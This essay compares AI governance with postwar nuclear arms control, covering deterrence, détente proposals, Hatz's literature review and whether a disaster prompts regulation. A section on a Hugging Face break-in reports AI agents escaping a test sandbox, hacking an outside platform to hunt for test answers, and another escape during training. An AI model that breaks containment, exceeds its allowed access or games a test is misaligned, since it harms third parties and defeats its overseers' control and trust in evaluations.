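Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would use the threat of sabotage to lower the expected payoff of racing alone. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 3 and a sabotaged project at 1. If success is worth 4, mutual restraint is better than racing alone once sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of working. If success is worth 10, the chance has to be above about 78 per cent, and if it is worth 100, above about 98 per cent.

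A country with enough bombs to destroy its enemy gained little from building more, so a modest chance of retaliation could outweigh the gain. The value of AI has not visibly levelled off in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military invention, and think that the first country to have it might stay ahead indefinitely. The greater the advantage they expect, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter a country from pursuing it. They rely on the vulnerability of data centres for that deterrence, which is enough only if they are right about how hard a large project is to defend.

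Treaties face the same problem. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and co-authors argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The major powers have no comparable idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Until they do, each may believe that a little more progress would put it safely ahead.

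### The case for détente

In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson argued for détente, a negotiated relaxation of tension, between the United States and China in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper. Ferguson (2026) compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic expected others to match it within six to 18 months. Ferguson argues that until then China has reason to fear an American cyberattack and might act first.

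He thinks the most likely target is Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, because it could claim the right to collect customs duties on goods entering the island and leave the United States to decide whether to resist. This danger differs from the one in *Superintelligence Strategy* because China would be seizing the supply of chips instead of disabling an American project. An agreement to leave data centres alone would therefore not remove the main temptation.

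Ferguson wants the United States and China to agree on AI arms control and to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading. He also wants a binding agreement among AI companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up with the United States, but he argues that China should talk now because it is behind. For the United States, which has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, he points to the cost of an arms race.

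Ferguson's argument about China is only half convincing. A weaker country has good reason to want its rival to stop, but not to accept a deal that keeps it in second place. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan partly for this reason. The United States would probably have to give up part of its lead, and Ferguson does not say how much or how each side would check that the other was complying. A pact to keep powerful models from everyone else would be easier to agree on, but it would leave the American lead intact, and in his account that lead gives China a reason to move against Taiwan.

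## How far AI resembles the bomb

After 1945, governments and their advisers tried or proposed five main ways of living with atomic energy.

| | What it covered | Who held power | How anyone would check | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Fissile material, plants and atomic information in the United States | A civilian commission and the president | Inspection of contractors, criminal penalties and a committee of Congress | A government monopoly, which Congress began to loosen in 1954 |
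| Acheson–Lilienthal Report, 1946 | Uranium mines and dangerous plants everywhere | An international authority that owned them | Any mine or plant outside the authority would be a violation in itself | Never in force, though Baruch kept much of it |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Much the same, with looser control of mines | The authority, backed by punishments that no country could veto | A survey of ore, then inspection | Ten votes to none in the UN commission, but no treaty |
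| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1957 | Nuclear material in countries without the bomb | Governments, five of which kept their weapons | Accounts, seals, cameras and inspectors | Nine countries with nuclear weapons today |
| Deterrence | The use of bombs, not their possession | Every government whose weapons could survive an attack | Mostly each side's own intelligence | No nuclear attack since 1945, but several narrow escapes |

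The three measures that took effect let the United States keep its bombs, while the two that would have taken them away never started. They also dealt mainly with things people can see or count, such as fuel rods, missile silos and explosions. The 1946 Act tried to control knowledge too, but Soviet spies had already taken much of it.

### The general-purpose objection

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the analyst Lauren Kahn argued in AI Frontiers in June 2025 that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, it is used across most of the economy. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the atom's most important use in world politics has been the bomb. They expect most AI to be commercial, and much military AI to support officers' decisions rather than fire weapons.

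Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that anyone can withhold AI the way governments have withheld fissile material. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them. Advanced chips come closest to meeting that condition, but smugglers have taken them to China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. In their view, export controls give a government time, which it then has to decide how to use.

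They also see a difference in military value. Even one old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its performance. They accept that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but call it an "ambiguous and unproven concept".

The objection that AI is general-purpose is very strong against any scheme that would treat all AI like plutonium, but weaker against proposals that cover only the largest training runs. Atomic energy had harmless uses too, and the Acheson–Lilienthal board proposed leaving medical tracers alone while putting enrichment plants under international ownership. AI is harder to divide this way. The same model can repair a company's software and find a way to break into someone else's, so a regulator cannot separate the two uses by facility. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests,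 which is AI's closest equivalent to denaturing, but other people can undo this training very cheaply.

Events since 2025 partly support Horowitz and Kahn on chips, though not quite for the reasons they gave. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell an advanced chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, but the total was about six times the 145,000 chips that a large training run might need. The government could have refused these licences, so it had some control over who got the chips, but it relaxed that control after months of lobbying by Nvidia. Any limit on the supply of a technology with so many paying customers is under constant pressure.

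Models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction have been compared to having more people with physics doctorates, whom governments do not regulate like weapons. This comparison is too relaxed about the models, because a university takes years to train each physicist, while anyone with a model's weights can copy it in hours.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather model AI governance on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization. The FDA model would be much stricter than current American practice on AI, because the agency can keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. Aviation rules work partly because an airline suffers when its own planes crash. Such rules are less effective against a government that expects to gain by secretly breaking them, which is the problem nuclear safeguards address.

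### Zaidi and Dafoe's differences since 2021

In March 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed seven differences between the two technologies and four between the historical settings. The table summarises each one, with a judgement on how it has held up.

| Difference in 2021 | Since then |
|---|---|
| Companies lead AI, while states controlled atomic energy | Stronger: several rival companies are now at the frontier |
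| AI research is open, while atomic work was secret | Weaker: leading developers keep some of their best models to themselves |
| AI is already widespread, and easier to enter | Stronger on its spread, weaker on entry at the frontier, which takes vast numbers of chips |
| The dangers of AI are harder to picture | Weaker: there are now recorded incidents |
| AI accidents are harder to prevent | Stronger: agents have reportedly escaped even after a company tightened its security |
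| AI is harder to verify | Little changed: checks on chips remain mostly proposals |
| AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling | Little changed |
| Atomic control followed a catastrophic war | Unchanged |
| People had seen what the bomb could do | Slightly weaker: the incidents of 2026 were public but did little damage |
| The great powers of 1945 had interests more sharply opposed than today's | Weaker: the United States and China now compete openly for the lead |
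| The great powers of 1945 knew less about each other | Weaker: companies hold most of the information about what their models can do |

AI development has become more secretive, though the change is easy to overlook because many companies still publish their models. In 2021 a foreign government could learn much of what it wanted to know about AI from published papers. Now a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before outsiders hear of it, and rivals have to guess what it can do, as Soviet and American officials did about each other's bombs.

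The rivalry between the great powers has also come to look more like that of 1946. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, that competition between the United States and China has stalled talks on global AI governance. They think China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The United States has no incentive to restrict its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Stalin objected to inspectors for similar reasons, though he was protecting the locations of his plants as well as technical secrets.

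Most of the differences between AI and the bomb that have shrunk since 2021 had made AI look easier to govern. AI development has become more secretive and the main rivals more hostile. Private ownership, which makes AI harder to govern, has become more entrenched. The main exception is that people can now point to actual incidents instead of relying on theory.

### What Hatz's review found

Hatz thinks that critics who list such differences often misunderstand what the analogy is for. Her review searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English on AI and nuclear governance, then followed up the reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations for AI, or only wanted existing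 law to cover particular uses of AI. This left 43, which she sorted into four problem areas:

- **Early development of a powerful technology.** These works study the years of Szilard, Bohr and Baruch.
- **International security and strategy.** In a model by Stafford and colleagues, for example, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.
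- **International institutions and agreements.** Hickey draws on a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles to argue that inspectors will need a technical way to tell permitted AI systems from forbidden ones.
- **Safety regulation at home.** Some works borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations, under which an operator must show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit. Trout looks at nuclear liability law, which makes the operator pay for an accident but often caps the amount and requires insurance.

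Hatz found the fourth group the most optimistic, perhaps because it asks least of rival governments.

Across the 43 works, Hatz found three uses of the analogy that do not require AI to be much like the bomb. Writers use concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, to describe how competition over AI differs from the Cold War. Failures such as the Baruch Plan serve as warnings. And because governments once seriously discussed putting the world's uranium under a single owner, people can propose something as drastic for AI without sounding absurd.

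This is a good answer to anyone who would reject the comparison altogether. It is not a defence of the institutions that Horowitz and Kahn criticise, and Hatz does not claim it is. She considers it useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and Horowitz and Kahn give several examples of such policies.

But warnings probably need more similarity between the two cases than she allows. The warning drawn from the Baruch Plan, against making the weaker side reveal its secrets first, applies to AI only if the weaker side has secrets worth protecting and the stronger side can walk away after seeing them. A wider range of options can also include bad ones. Hatz lists proposals for an AI Manhattan Project among the ideas inspired by the nuclear precedent, so the analogy has helped make both racing and treaties respectable.

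Because she chose works that draw lessons from nuclear history, most of the researchers she reviewed must already have thought it worth studying. Her review shows how they use the comparison, but not whether the history of aviation or medicine would serve them better.

### Whether governments need a disaster

On 6 July 2026 the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, pointed out that international agreement on nuclear technology had come only after Hiroshima. "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act," she wrote, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). The same day, Chesterman and Hall (2026) called for a global AI agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*.

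Hiroshima made people more willing to consider new institutions. *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, in *The Nation*, recalls that within days the magazine's editor, Freda Kirchwey, was calling for "a comparable revolution in men's thinking". But the physicist J. D. Bernal, writing in the magazine a few weeks later, doubted that governments and companies would behave any better with atomic energy than they had with earlier inventions. Hiroshima also prompted Stalin to order a crash programme to build a bomb. Other governments could see from the ruined city both the danger the bomb posed to them and the advantage of having one.

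Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis. They point to Chernobyl, which led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked, and to the banking crisis of 2007–08, which produced new capital rules and an international Financial Stability Board. They think four conditions decide whether a crisis leads to lasting rules:

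- people understand it as a shared danger and not as someone's isolated failure
- someone has the accepted authority to act quickly
- institutions already exist that can turn decisions into action
- the main parties have reasons to want the same outcome

Hiroshima clearly met only the first of the paper's four conditions. Truman had the authority to open talks, but let one adviser after another decide what to propose. The United Nations barely existed, and no international body had any technical knowledge of atomic energy. American and Soviet interests were opposed. Chernobyl came nearly thirty years after the IAEA opened, so governments had somewhere to negotiate. The four conditions therefore explain fairly well why Chernobyl, the smaller disaster, led to binding rules sooner.

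The paper's three detailed case studies are all crises, so they do not show that a crisis is necessary, and they offer little evidence about rules that governments made in advance. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, largely because they feared that many more countries would get the bomb, not because one of those countries had used it. A near miss may also be enough. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both the United States and the Soviet Union, whereas Hiroshima had given the United States an advantage. In 1963, the year after the crisis, the two countries set up a direct line between their capitals and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

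### The break-in at Hugging Face

Days after Cooper's warning, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents guessed that the platform might hold the answers to the test and went looking for them. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

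OpenAI later said that the main model involved was an internal one with reduced safeguards, and called the incident a "warning shot". In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleged that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents during testing, though it had made only 27 public. Those occasions were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. The state also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during a training run. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but staff took two hours to stop the run.

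The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people, and anyone could understand the destruction from photographs. Most people noticed no effect on their lives from the break-in, which specialists had to reconstruct from computer records. In 1945 the American government knew more about the bomb than anyone else and decided what to publish, whereas governments in 2026 depended largely on the companies involved for the facts about the break-in.

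Rivals might also draw different lessons from the two events. At Hiroshima the bomb did what the United States wanted, so other governments had reason to want one. The agents did something OpenAI had not asked for, and a system that may disobey is less attractive to copy. But they also showed they could break into an outside company's computers, and a foreign intelligence service might care more about that ability.

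### What governments did next

Some politicians reacted to the break-in about as quickly as politicians in 1945 reacted to the bomb. The table counts days from the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July 2026.

| After Hiroshima | After the break-in |
|---|---|
| Day 58: Truman's message to Congress | Day 49: two members of Congress announce a bill on the security of AI agents |
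| Day 101: American, British and Canadian declaration on control | Day 75: White House accord with six companies |
| Day 142: agreement with the Soviet Union on a UN commission | Day 123: California sues OpenAI |
| Day 360: Atomic Energy Act becomes law | Day 141: still no consensus in Congress on a federal law |

A Democrat and a Republican proposed the House bill, which would set security standards for companies (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). Senators from both parties then demanded information from OpenAI. At a hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. Sam Altman had declined to appear. Senators disagreed over whether slowing down would give China the lead (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Truman's Cabinet had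 much the same argument about the Soviet Union in September 1945.

In November the Democrats won large majorities in both chambers, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. A voter worried about a nearby data centre rather than AI safety could also have said yes. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties then formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation, which will use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out why when an AI system malfunctions. On 18 November two senators wrote to Jay Clayton, chair of the White House Super Intelligence Task Force, warning that defences against AI-enabled attacks were "not keeping pace", according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026).

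By 4 December several bills were circulating, with proposals such as independent testing, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch systems off. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which of them might pass. In a September poll it cites, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. A new group called Irreplaceable had begun a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt frontier AI development. The freeze movement grew more than thirty years after nuclear weapons were last used in war.

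Congress had not passed an atomic law by this stage either, so the break-in does not look much less effective than Hiroshima at prompting domestic legislation. The international response to the break-in was slower. By day 142 after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union had agreed to take part in a UN commission on atomic energy. In December 2026, Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, was still urging Britain to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek global safeguards, and thought Britain would need the support of both the United States and China.

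It is hard to know how much of this activity the break-in caused. Public worry about AI was already growing, other companies had reported escapes, and Cooper and others had called for action before anyone knew about Hugging Face. The *Foreign Affairs* essay expressed doubt that incidents of this kind would create lasting public pressure. The election result is some evidence against that view, but a few months is too short to judge whether the pressure will last.

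### Garton Ash on an AI Hiroshima

The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) is more pessimistic than the Chatham House researchers. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, published in August, he puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90 per cent but doubts that even a very large one would unite governments. He compares the industry to ten Manhattan Projects run by fiercely competing companies. He sees no obvious equivalent of mutual assured destruction to restrain the United States and China, and expects the first major disaster to hurt some countries, companies and people much more than others.

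The evidence best supports his last point. Wilkinson and colleagues also conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce comprehensive rules if it harms all the major powers equally, as the banking crisis did. If an AI system disabled Chinese hospitals but not American ones, for example, China might demand controls while the United States blamed poor Chinese security.

Garton Ash notes that 25 years passed between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty taking effect. That interval may make the response look slower than it was, since governments had a plan for international control within a year. It also overstates Hiroshima's role in producing the treaty, which owed a good deal to later events, including the Soviet bomb and the Cuban missile crisis. The number of competing companies is a better reason for pessimism at home than abroad, because a sufficiently frightened government could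 still regulate all of them.

### Inferring from one history

A single failure is weak evidence about whether the next attempt will succeed. Suppose someone has no idea how often talks on controlling a dangerous technology succeed, and so treats every chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, one failure lowers the expected chance of success from a half to a third, but leaves a 95 per cent probability that the true chance lies between 1 and 84 per cent. The calculation also applies only if talks on AI would be of the same kind as those of 1946, which critics of the analogy deny.

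The five arrangements compared above are not five separate tests, because nearly all of them involved the same few governments and each postwar arrangement was partly a response to what had happened to earlier ones. Similarly, 43 works on nuclear lessons for AI do not provide 43 separate pieces of evidence, since many of them study the same events.

The long peace under deterrence is a single run of history too. If the risk of nuclear war had been a steady 1 per cent a year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 8 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether deterrence is fairly safe or whether it is dangerous and we have been lucky. The Nation also points out that if a nuclear war had happened, there might be nobody left to record it.

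Zaidi and Dafoe try to learn more from their one case by studying the decisions within it. A researcher can see why Stimson changed his mind, or how secrecy misled officials, even without knowing how often such talks fail. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest the next best comparison is the effort between 1920 and 1945 to put aviation under international control. Studying it would show whether the same difficulties arise with a technology already in commercial use.

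Historians also know much less about the Soviet side of the episode than about the American side. They can more easily say what the Americans might have done differently in 1945 and 1946 than whether those changes would have altered the Soviet answer.
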